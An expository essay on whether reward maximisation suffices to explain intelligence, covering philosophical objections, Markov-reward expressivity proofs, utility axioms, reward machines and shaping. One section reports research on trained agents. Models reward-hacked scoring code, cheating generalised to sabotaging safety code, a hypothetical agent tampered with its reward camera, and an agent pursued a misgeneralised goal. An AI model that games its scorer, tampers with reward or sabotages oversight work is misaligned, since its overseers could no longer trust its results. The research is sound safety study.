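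Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology against a single reward. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Even for salt alone, the body has separate signals from the tongue, the gut and the blood. Dopamine doesn't look like a master reward, because the brain releases it when a reward is better than expected, not for every reward. They grant that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may represent something like a common currency, but object that the relative values of different rewards keep changing, as when food becomes worth more to a hungry animal.

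This last objection is weak. In the textbook formalism, a robot's battery is part of its environment, and so would an animal's stomach be. A single reward function can therefore give more reward for food when the stomach is empty.

They also consider whether an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as animals evolved a sense of taste that rewards them long before the nutrients do any good. They answer that the agent would have to modify its own structure, so it is more practical for engineers to design several objectives from the start. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can also adjust at once when priorities change. This is reasonable advice to engineers, but it doesn't show that one reward could not have produced the internal ones.

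Vamplew and colleagues argue that reward needs more than one component. Even if they are right, their agents still do everything for reward, so the argument does not directly support adding a second principle alongside reward.

Abel and colleagues raise the deeper worry that some goods may not be comparable at all. They quote the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observed that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. They ask how one would measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. A reward function has to compare them this way, because one of the axioms behind scalar reward requires a ranking of every pair.

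Many people who are undecided between the walk and the breakfast would be just as undecided if the breakfast came with better jam. This counts against the reply that the two are equally good, since better jam would then make breakfast the winner. A more promising reply is that these people have a ranking but don't know what it is, just as someone may not know which of two films she would enjoy more. This is hard to rule out, though it seems odd that the uncertainty should persist in someone who has had hundreds of walks and breakfasts.

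Another reply is that incomparability leads people into bad trades. Someone might swap the breakfast with good jam for the walk, and then the walk for a breakfast with plain jam, with neither swap looking wrong to her. This shows that incomparability can leave people worse off, but it doesn't show that people can compare all goods. Abel and colleagues ask researchers to notice which goals reward excludes and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't conclude that researchers should give up reward.

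### Economic man and behaviourism

The defences so far allow the reward to include whatever an agent turns out to care about. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argued that two similar theories had already failed. These were *Homo economicus*, which models people as pursuing wealth efficiently, and behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reward and punishment.

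Glukhov argues against *Homo economicus* by pointing to people who start innovative businesses. He thinks the typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing, or even lose a little, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. He makes a similar point about crime, which continues even though the typical criminal would earn more over a lifetime by other means.

These examples refute the claim that people maximise income, but reward needn't be money. The founder may enjoy the work. The thief may discount the future heavily. With a discount factor of 0.5 per year, £5,000 in three years is worth only £625 today, less than £1,000 now. Glukhov anticipates the reply about the founder. He says that once a sense of calling and personal fulfilment count as reward, it seems impossible to identify what entrepreneurs are maximising or how they would know they were maximising it.

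He puts more weight on commitment, the sort of persistence found in marriage, friendship and serial entrepreneurship. He argues that people who cared only about reward would break rules whenever doing so was rewarding. The usual reply is that a reputation for keeping promises brings more reward in the long run. This reply doesn't cover a promise to a dying friend that nobody else knows about. A defender can say that the habit of keeping promises formed in cases where it was rewarded and then carried over to this one. This is plausible, but it gives up the idea that the person is keeping this particular promise for the sake of reward.

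Glukhov also uses one of the 2021 paper's examples against it. Silver and his co-authors imagine a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and so learns, among other things, to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov notes that the robot could also get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a person would have to tell the robot in advance what it must not do. This is a good reason not to give a powerful robot such a simple reward, but it doesn't give us good reason to doubt that the robot would be intelligent, because getting rid of a family without being stopped takes a lot of planning.

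The 2021 paper anticipates the comparison with behaviourism and replies that a reinforcement learning agent can construct and use internal state. Glukhov answers that even the most radical behaviourists allowed for internal states and only denied them a leading role. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Richard Sutton said that, as he understood the old controversy, behaviourists would not let anyone talk about what goes on inside the mind. He thought that this "obviously doesn't apply to modern AI", which studies the algorithms inside.

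Sutton is right about this difference. A robot that remembers which end of the corridor it saw last responds to more than the wall in front of it. But one of the best-known objections to behaviourism, which has little to do with inner states, also applies to reward.

### The triviality dilemma

In a 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, Noam Chomsky objected that Skinner could explain any remark by supposing a past reward, without evidence that the reward had occurred. Roitblat retells one of Chomsky's examples in the TechTalks article. Someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". On Skinner's account, some feature of the painting prompted the word, because saying "Dutch" in the presence of that feature had brought a reward before. If the person had instead said "crooked", "hideous" or "let's get some lunch", Skinner would have had to suppose a different feature and a different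 past reward.

The same problem has an exact form in reinforcement learning. Take any policy $\pi$ that picks one action in each state and doesn't use memory, and define the reward

$$r(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ collects 1 at every step, which is the most any agent can collect, so the policy is optimal however pointless it is. For example, a robot that drives into the end wall of the corridor forever maximises the reward for driving into the wall. If a policy chooses actions at random, the reward can be 1 for every action it might take. Setting the reward to 0 everywhere is even simpler, and makes every policy optimal.

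The claim that an agent maximises some reward excludes almost nothing. One can test it only by specifying the reward. For example, if squirrels bury nuts only to keep their hunger down, a squirrel that has always had a full bowl, and has had every chance to learn that the bowl never runs out, should stop burying them. If it carries on, the hunger explanation is false. One could save the explanation by adding a reward for burying nuts, but it would then be that the squirrel buries nuts because it finds burying nuts rewarding. Roitblat compares this kind of explanation to a joke in Molière, where a student doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

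An explanation that names a benefit can be tested. Roitblat borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who criticised the theory that Aztec human sacrifice was a response to a shortage of meat. If the theory were right, one would expect the Aztecs to have shared the meat widely and wasted little. But other protein was readily available, and only privileged people, who already had enough food, ate the victims, and they ate only certain parts.

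Silver and colleagues acknowledge that one can encode any behaviour by choosing a reward for the purpose, but they make a much stronger claim. They say that abilities will arise from rewards that don't specify them, as memory might arise from a reward for satiation. This claim is substantive, but their argument for it is sometimes true by definition. They define a good agent as one that does well at maximising reward, perhaps by algorithms that nobody has discovered yet, and they argue that such an agent will have whatever abilities its environment demands. But if high reward in some environment requires language, then any agent that gets high reward there must have language. If a trained agent never learns to speak, one can always say that the agent wasn't good enough or that the environment didn't demand speech.

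They further conjecture that powerful learning agents in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. This is easier to test, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience it would take, so any test must fix the amount of experience in advance, along with the reward, the environment and the learning algorithm.

Roitblat also calls the hypothesis circular, because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measures that ability by reward. Sutton more or less accepts this in the AIhub discussion, where he says that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But this makes only part of the hypothesis trivial. Whether reward-maximisers would develop perception, language or the habit of writing notes remains an open question, just as defining the best tennis player as the one who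 is best at winning matches doesn't settle whether she has a strong backhand.

One can also avoid the dilemma by making a weaker claim. Sutton said in an interview that reward is enough "for the problem", not for the solution. Course slides from McGill University similarly introduce the paper as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could serve as a single, overarching problem formulation. A problem formulation can be unhelpful but not false, and it doesn't commit anyone to a view about what drives agents.

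Moral philosophers faced a similar dilemma long before psychologists did. In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), Joseph Butler criticised psychological egoism, the view that people always act out of self-interest. He granted that one could call every action self-interested, since every desire belongs to the person who has it. But we would still need different words to distinguish someone who coolly calculates his own advantage from someone who ruins himself for revenge or friendship.

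Butler also argued that pleasure often depends on a prior desire for something else. A person enjoys revenge only if they already want it. A woman who enjoys having a tidy desk may enjoy it because she wanted it tidy, in which case she didn't tidy it for the enjoyment. The argument applies less well to reinforcement learning, because a designer can attach reward to anything, whether or not the agent wants it yet, and the agent may come to want it as a result. Babies, too, seem to enjoy sweet things before they have learned to want them.

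### Three meanings of "driver"

Many of these arguments talk past one another, because "reward drives the agent" can mean three things:

- *Description*: an observer can predict what the agent does by assuming that it maximises a certain reward.
- *Selection*: a process such as training or evolution made the agent what it is by favouring behaviour that brought more reward.
- *Motive*: the agent itself represents reward and acts in order to get it.

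A dog whose owner used treats to teach it to sit at kerbs may still sit at every kerb years after the last treat. The treats selected the behaviour, but the dog might now sit because it hopes for a treat, because it wants its owner's approval, or out of habit with no further aim. An observer who describes the dog as maximising treats will predict its behaviour at kerbs perfectly, but will be wrong about what it does when someone leaves an open bag of treats across the road, unless the dog wants treats.

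The triviality dilemma arises mainly when reward is used to describe behaviour, since some reward will always fit. Silver and his co-authors use the language of description ("can be understood as") but argue mostly about selection, since they explain abilities as what an agent needs to do well. The secret promise to a dying friend, Butler's vengeful man and incomparable goods are problems for the claim that reward is an agent's only motive. An agent whose only motive is a numerical reward can't treat goods as incomparable, but a process that selects for reward might well produce a creature that does.

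The second principle that Harutyunyan and colleagues call for needs the same care, because reward could have selected for a separate motive to arrange one's surroundings.

### Whether trained agents seek reward

In artificial agents, researchers can study selection and motive separately, because they know exactly which reward they used in training. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent with reward doesn't automatically make reward its goal. His argument starts from how training works. In a simple policy-gradient method, which adjusts a neural network directly towards better actions, each update has the form

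$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $G_t$ is the return that followed action $a_t$. The gradient gives the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely, and the return scales the change. Reward therefore acts on the network from outside, and the network needn't receive it as an input or represent it at all.

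Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the success, such as "if there is rubbish in front of me, grab it". If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no reason to press the button itself unless it already wants reward, and training has so far strengthened an interest in rubbish instead. Similarly, most people who know that heroin is intensely pleasurable don't set out to try it.

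In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues show that an agent can learn to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still highly competent but pursuing neither the coin nor the reward.

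One of the two main replies to Turner is Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), which argues that training will tend to favour agents that do pursue reward. Human evaluators make mistakes, and when they do, an agent that aims at a high rating will score higher than one that aims at what the evaluators wanted. This argument holds only if training at some point produces an agent that aims at ratings. Turner's robot never begins to pursue reward, but an agent that learned about its own training from a large body of text might.

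Cohen, Hutter and Osborne gave a different reply in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They consider an agent that plans by forming hypotheses about what causes its reward. Suppose a box displays a number that measures how well the world is going, and a camera passes the number to the agent as its reward. The hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box fits the data no better than the hypothesis that it depends on what the camera sees. If the agent tests them by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera, it will learn that the paper produces reward. Such an agent seeks reward by design, so the argument is compatible with Turner's, but it shows that his conclusion depends on how the agent makes decisions.

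Evidence from language models is mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several models had exploited flaws in its scoring. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to speed up a piece of code. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. So o3 hadn't misunderstood the task. But it may have been aiming for a high score, or it may have learned in training to use shortcuts that work, without any further aim.

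*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) examined the effects of such cheating. Researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour did not appear.

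Both versions of the model learned to earn reward by cheating, yet they behaved very differently elsewhere. This supports Turner's main claim, because the reward alone did not determine what the model came to seek. But one or both versions may still have sought reward. A more direct test would be to tell a model about a new scoring rule that conflicts with its old habits, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

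### Values in how an agent divides its options

All of these arguments assume that an agent's values, if it has any, lie in its rewards or goals. Aronowitz (2024) argued in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some of them lie in the agent's state space, the way it divides up the situations and options it considers. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different lunch than "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz thinks Masha still partly values her former way of life, because it survives in how she divides up her options.

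The obvious alternative is that a state space merely reflects an agent's values. Aronowitz shows how this could work with agents in a hedge maze. One trims the hedges, another finds the way out and another clears the paths. The trimmer needs to represent the height of the hedges, the navigator needs only a floor plan, and the clearer needs to know how heavy the obstacles are. A designer can choose the best simplified representation $c$ for each of them by calculating

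$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

Here VOR is the value of the representation, $U(\pi_c)$ is the expected utility of the best plan the agent can make with it, and $C(c)$ is the cost of using it. You could guess each agent's job from its state space only because the designer derived the state space from the reward. In this case, Aronowitz agrees that all the value lies in the reward.

Aronowitz argues that people are different, because their state spaces have other sources. In one experiment she cites, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe movement. Memory also keeps old divisions in place, because redrawing them whenever our values changed would take a lot of computation. So people's current rewards don't determine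 how they divide up the world, and the other influences aren't just noise. Aronowitz concludes that state spaces are part of what it is for people to value things, though she restricts this claim to agents with limited computing power.

The two views differ in practice when what a person cares about conflicts with how they frame their decisions. Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. He chooses between single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating would do much more to protect birds. If values lie only in rewards, Hamza cares fully about birds and has set up his decision badly. If he does this regularly, Aronowitz would say he is ambivalent, and that he could become consistent either by changing how he thinks about windows or by caring less about birds. Zaid, by contrast, doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects them.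 Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring.

Aronowitz's evidence gives stronger support to the claim that current rewards don't determine state spaces than to the claim that state spaces contain values. Someone who grew up using miles may still think in miles after moving to France, but that doesn't mean she values miles. Aronowitz needs a way to distinguish Masha's case from this one. Having an intelligible history can't be the difference, because both ways of dividing up states have one. Aronowitz also says she knows of no study of whether people's past values persist in their current state spaces.

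Still, the argument exposes a gap in accounts that begin with reward. An agent without a Markov state has to build its own state, so it must draw some distinctions before it can estimate value. A designer with the formula above could choose those distinctions to suit the reward, but someone planning her lunch hasn't compared every way of dividing up the menu. Her choice depends partly on a division she didn't choose for the sake of reward, even if she picks the option she expects to enjoy most.

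## What reward functions can and cannot express

The way an agent groups situations into states also limits the goals that a reward can express. A Markov reward can't distinguish situations that share a state, so it can't express a goal that depends on the differences between them. Since 2021, researchers have worked out which goals this rules out and how to make them expressible.

### Goals as orderings

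Proving that a reward can or can't express a goal requires a definition of a goal that doesn't mention reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only through a reward function. This separates the question of what the task is from the question of whether a reward can convey it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup co-wrote this paper five years before their own argument about reward.

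Naming the best behaviour doesn't fully define a task, because it leaves all other behaviour unranked. On a grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" doesn't settle whether standing still forever is better than walking into the fire. Abel and colleagues therefore considered three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
- an ordering over policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
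- an ordering over trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. It expresses an ordering of policies if their values follow that order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do.

A set containing one policy is usually easy to express. As in the triviality dilemma, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other. This fails only if another policy differs from it solely in states the agent never reaches. For example, a corridor robot that starts in cell 1 and heads right will dock without entering cell 4, so no reward can make the policy's value depend on what the robot would have done there. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that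 nobody prefers one policy to another if both lead to the same histories.

### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose a robot cook makes lunch and then dinner, and can make either soup or curry each time. The customers want one of each, in either order. The state is the current meal (lunch or dinner), which is enough to predict the next state because dinner follows lunch whatever the robot cooks. A policy chooses a dish for each meal, and the acceptable policies are soup then curry and curry then soup.

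Call soup action 1 and curry action 2. A Markov reward then consists of four numbers: $r_L(1)$ and $r_L(2)$ for the two dishes at lunch, and $r_D(1)$ and $r_D(2)$ for the two dishes at dinner. The policy of cooking $a$ at lunch and $b$ at dinner has the value

$$V(a,b) = r_L(a) + \gamma\, r_D(b)$$

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies and regrouping gives

$$V(1,2) + V(2,1) = r_L(1) + \gamma\, r_D(2) + r_L(2) + \gamma\, r_D(1)$$

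$$= [\,r_L(1) + \gamma\, r_D(1)\,] + [\,r_L(2) + \gamma\, r_D(2)\,]$$

$$= V(1,1) + V(2,2)$$

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the last. But the sums are equal, so no Markov reward can express the goal. The same holds if the robot cooks these two meals every day forever, since this multiplies all four values by $1/(1-\gamma^2)$.

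Suppose, for example, that the designer gives a reward of 1 for soup at lunch and 1 for curry at dinner. Without discounting, the robot earns 2 for soup then curry, but 0 for curry then soup, which is less than the 1 it would earn for cooking the same dish twice.

The proof doesn't assume that acceptable policies all have the same value, but for some tasks, requiring this determines whether a suitable reward function exists. Suppose the customers accept anything except curry twice. If the three acceptable policies had the same value, then by the equation, curry twice would have to have that value too. But if acceptable policies only need higher values than unacceptable ones, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each soup. Soup twice then has a value of 2, one of each has a value of 1, and curry twice has a value of 0.

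Abel and colleagues use a similar example with two states and two actions, and show that changing the discount factor or the way actions lead from state to state doesn't help. With a Markov reward, whether an action is best in one state can't depend on which of several equally good actions the agent takes in another. They also give the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is just the robot's position, no Markov reward expresses this task.

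Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether Markov rewards can express a particular goal. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the average discounted number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality, and linear programming can either find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. They applied this method to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and could express fewer as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that the cook is not a rare exception, but real goals are not random sets of policies, so we can't infer from the experiment how many of them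 have this problem.

### Adding what the state leaves out

Whether curry is a good dinner depends on what the robot made for lunch. The customers' goal is therefore relational, because it concerns the combination of the two choices and not either choice alone. If the reward can depend on the previous action, the designer can express this goal by giving a reward of 1 at dinner if the dish differs from lunch and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies then have a value of $\gamma$, and both unacceptable ones have a value of 0.

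The designer could instead add the previous action to the state, replacing "dinner" with "dinner after soup" and "dinner after curry". Curry at dinner then has two separate rewards, so the regrouping step in the proof no longer works. The reward for variety is now Markov, because it depends only on the current state and action.

The 2021 theorem therefore limits what a reward can express with a given state, but doesn't identify goals that no reward could express. Abel and colleagues deliberately kept the state fixed. They doubted that rewards based on the whole history were a reasonable target for learning, since the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

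The theorem also doesn't support adding a second principle of action to reward maximisation. A cook that cares only about reward will serve two different dishes once the designer has corrected the state to record the first dish. Harutyunyan and colleagues use "relational" for the fit between an agent and its surroundings, whereas the cook's goal relates two of its own actions.

### The axioms behind scalar reward

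Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which some reward expresses a person's preferences. They define a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, such as a 70% chance of docking in two steps and a 30% chance of never docking. Their theorem starts from four axioms due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, you prefer one of them or are indifferent.
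- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which you prefer.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Completeness rules out incomparable goods. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order.

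This already guarantees a reward of some kind. Let the reward for taking step $t$ after history $h$ be the resulting change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ means $h$ followed by $t$. If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened so far.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In terms of utility, it states that for any step $t$ and any futures $A$ and $B$,

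$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. In words, an extra step at the start can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse it. The axiom itself doesn't mention utility, only indifference between lotteries. Suppose $\gamma(t) = 1$ and a coin toss decides whether you spend your holiday at the beach or in the mountains. One of the two holidays would have to start with a day at the airport. The axiom requires you not to mind which one, even if you much prefer the beach.

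The Markov reward follows quickly. Taking $B$ to be the empty history, which has a utility of 0, gives

$$u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

If we define $r(t)$ as $u(t)$, the utility of a history is a discounted sum of rewards, each depending only on the latest step. Conversely, any preferences that come from such a sum satisfy all five axioms. So the axioms hold exactly when a Markov reward can express the preferences, provided the discount factor can vary from step to step.

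The cook's customers violate the fifth axiom. After soup at lunch they prefer curry at dinner, so the axiom requires $u(\text{curry at dinner}) > u(\text{soup at dinner})$. After curry at lunch they prefer soup at dinner, so the axiom requires the opposite.

None of this assumes that the environment is Markov. Bowling and colleagues let each observation and action depend on the whole history. A reward can be Markov even when the environment, as the agent observes it, is not. For example, the corridor robot's camera can't distinguish cells 2 and 4, so its observations aren't a Markov state, but a reward of 1 for seeing the dock still expresses the goal of docking quickly.

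The goal might also depend on something the agent can't observe, such as whether the robot is scratching the floor. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by defining preferences over what the designer observes. In a POMDP, for example, the reward can depend on the hidden state. So a non-Markov environment doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis. Harutyunyan and colleagues need more than that to show that reward is insufficient, and they rely on claims about learning and what drives behaviour.

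Some sensible goals violate the axioms. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible, subject to an overall crash risk of at most 1%. Plan A gives 100 trips with a 1% risk, and plan B gives 120 trips with a 2% risk. The firm chooses A, because B breaks the rule. Now suppose it tosses a coin and keeps its taxis in the garage if the coin lands heads. Plan A then gives an average of 50 trips with a 0.5% risk, and plan B gives 60 trips with a 1% risk, so the firm prefers B. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed its preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints like this can also violate continuity.

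Attitudes to risk can cause a different problem. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. Like the cook, it needs to remember what happened first, and adding the first reward to the state solves the problem.

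Real people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply to this objection that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so irrational behaviour needn't mean that the goal is irrational. This reply works for someone who wants to save money but keeps forgetting to cancel subscriptions, though less well for the taxi firm, which states its goal clearly and pursues it competently.

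### Weaker axioms and richer rewards

Relaxing the axioms leads to other kinds of reward. A year before Bowling and colleagues published their theorem, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had added a different axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Their axiom, memorylessness, requires only that your ranking of possible futures from a given state doesn't depend on how you got there. Each step then has a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$ on everything after it:

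$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(A)$$

The multiplier works like a discount factor but can be greater than 1. For example, a game show might let a contestant double the prizes in all later rounds. Doubling wins nothing immediately, so its reward is 0, but its multiplier is 2. An ordinary sum of rewards could express this only if the state included the current stakes. If every policy has a well-defined value, the best policy still doesn't have to depend on the past.

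Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also describe goals for which only the result matters. In freestyle swimming, for instance, all routes to the same result are equally good, whereas in gymnastics the movements themselves count. When only the start and end matter, utility is a number assigned to the final state minus a number assigned to the first.

Dropping the continuity axiom allows rewards with more than one number. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms can still have a utility function, but its values may be lists of numbers. These lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, so the second entry matters only if the first entries are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extended this result to agents that act over many steps.

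An agent may consider one outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Some parents claim to give their child's safety this strict priority over cleanliness. Two numbers for each outcome, compared in order, are enough to express this preference. A safe outcome $o$ has utility $(0, u'(o))$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility function, and the unsafe outcome has utility $(-1, 0)$. The first number in a lottery's expected utility is then minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. If that probability is the same for two lotteries, the second number decides between them.

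Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a condition similar to having a discount factor below 1, a single policy is still best from every starting state, and it doesn't need memory or randomness. Scalar reward therefore isn't essential for the usual theory of optimal behaviour. Goals with constraints, like the taxi firm's, lack this guarantee of a single best policy without memory or randomness. They concede that strict priorities may be uncommon in practice, and that when the environment is known and fixed, a simpler scalar reward may be enough.

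Other preferences depend on the past. Someone used to good wine may no longer enjoy cheap wine. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) worked out how much of the past an agent with such preferences must remember when the number of steps is finite. He merges two histories if they have the same current physical state, are equally good under every plan for the future, and remain equivalent however the next step extends them. Under his axioms, the merged histories form the smallest state that allows step-by-step planning with a version of the Bellman equation. The wine drinker may need to remember only how strong her habit is. The cook needs to remember only today's lunch, even after years of cooking.

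### Reward machines

A reward machine provides this kind of memory. It has a finite number of internal states, changes state as events occur, and uses its state to determine the reward. In the version of the corridor where the robot is rewarded at the dock only after visiting both ends, five states are enough: neither end visited, window only, plant only, both ends, and finished. If the robot reaches the dock while the machine is in the "both ends" state, the machine moves to "finished" and gives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

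Combining the machine's state with the robot's cell gives at most 25 states, and the reward is Markov with respect to these. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, prove a general version of this result for their "reward monitors", a form of reward machine. A policy based only on the combined state can be optimal for the history-dependent goal. Their method builds the machine automatically from a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "do this, then eventually that".

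A finite machine can't remember everything, though. Suppose the goal is to visit the window and the plant equally often in a run of any length. The robot might visit the window any number of times before it visits the plant, so the machine would need a counter with no upper limit.

If the designer's computer keeps track of the machine's state and sends the robot only the reward, the robot has to remember for itself which ends it has visited. If the robot can read the machine's state, the machine serves as external memory, much like Otto's notebook, except that someone else writes the entries. Reward machines therefore explain how a designer can supply a missing state, but not why an agent would make one for itself.

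### The form and meaning of a reward

Many different reward functions can express the same goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares this to language, where "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" have different syntax but the same meaning. On this view, the numbers in a reward function are syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and a reward function gets its meaning from how it ranks policies.

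Reward shaping, for example, adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn. Suppose the corridor's designer encourages the robot to approach the dock by adding a reward of 0.45 for each move from cell 1 to cell 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the dock from cell 1 now earns 1.35. But going back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever earns about 2.37, so the bonus has changed the goal.

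The standard remedy is to penalise the robot for moving away as well. The designer chooses a number $\varphi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Let the potential be 0.5 in cells 2 and 4 and 0 elsewhere. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 still earns an extra 0.45, but leaving cell 2 reduces the reward by 0.5, so going back and forth earns nothing overall. Going straight to the dock earns $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, the same as before the designer added anything. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, her best plan is to alternate between good and bad days.

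Abel and Ho also point out that adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying all utilities by a positive number, leaves preferences unchanged. They apply the same argument to reward. It holds for multiplication, but adding a constant to the reward at each step can change the goal if some runs last longer than others. If the corridor robot received an extra 1 at every step, it would earn 2.8 by going straight to the dock from cell 1 and 10 by bumping into the wall forever.

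They also overstate the 2021 theorem. They write that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express, but Abel and colleagues proved only that some environments do. In a world with one state and two actions, for instance, a reward can favour either action or treat them equally.

The distinction is useful because it separates the behaviour a reward favours from how easy the reward is to use. Abel and Ho note that someone who wants to eat out less could instead aim to cook at home more. The two goals favour much the same behaviour, but it's easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

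### Learning and motivation

Abel and colleagues explicitly left the learning process out of their 2021 analysis. Their theorem and the later ones concern which policies a reward ranks highest, not whether an agent could find them. For example, a corridor robot without memory may never learn to slide the cone and use it, even though a reward of 1 for docking ranks that policy above tossing a coin at every wall. Two rewards that express the same task can also differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns from them, and reward shaping uses this difference to speed up learning.

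The theorems show that a reward function can represent certain preferences, not that an agent has those preferences because it wants reward. A gardener might want a good harvest and also like neat rows for their own sake, enough to give up a few carrots to keep them straight. If her preferences satisfy the five axioms, a single reward function with points for carrots and neatness represents them perfectly. The reward hypothesis would then be true of her, even though she doesn't straighten the rows for the sake of the harvest. The theorems are likewise compatible with Harutyunyan and colleagues' claim that agents have a separate drive to organise their surroundings.

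## Planning and learning when observations do not reveal the state

When observations don't reveal the state, what an agent will do to get a reward depends on whether it plans or learns, not only on which goals the reward can express. An ideal planner knows how its world works and can calculate without limit, while a learner has to find good behaviour by trial and error. Harutyunyan and colleagues' fourth premise, that reward maximisation explains spatial action badly, could therefore be false of planners and still true of many learners.

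### Belief states

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a large office building whose wheels sometimes slip and whose sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, without knowing which. Acting on the likelier guess could be a mistake, so it might do better to read a sign on the wall first.

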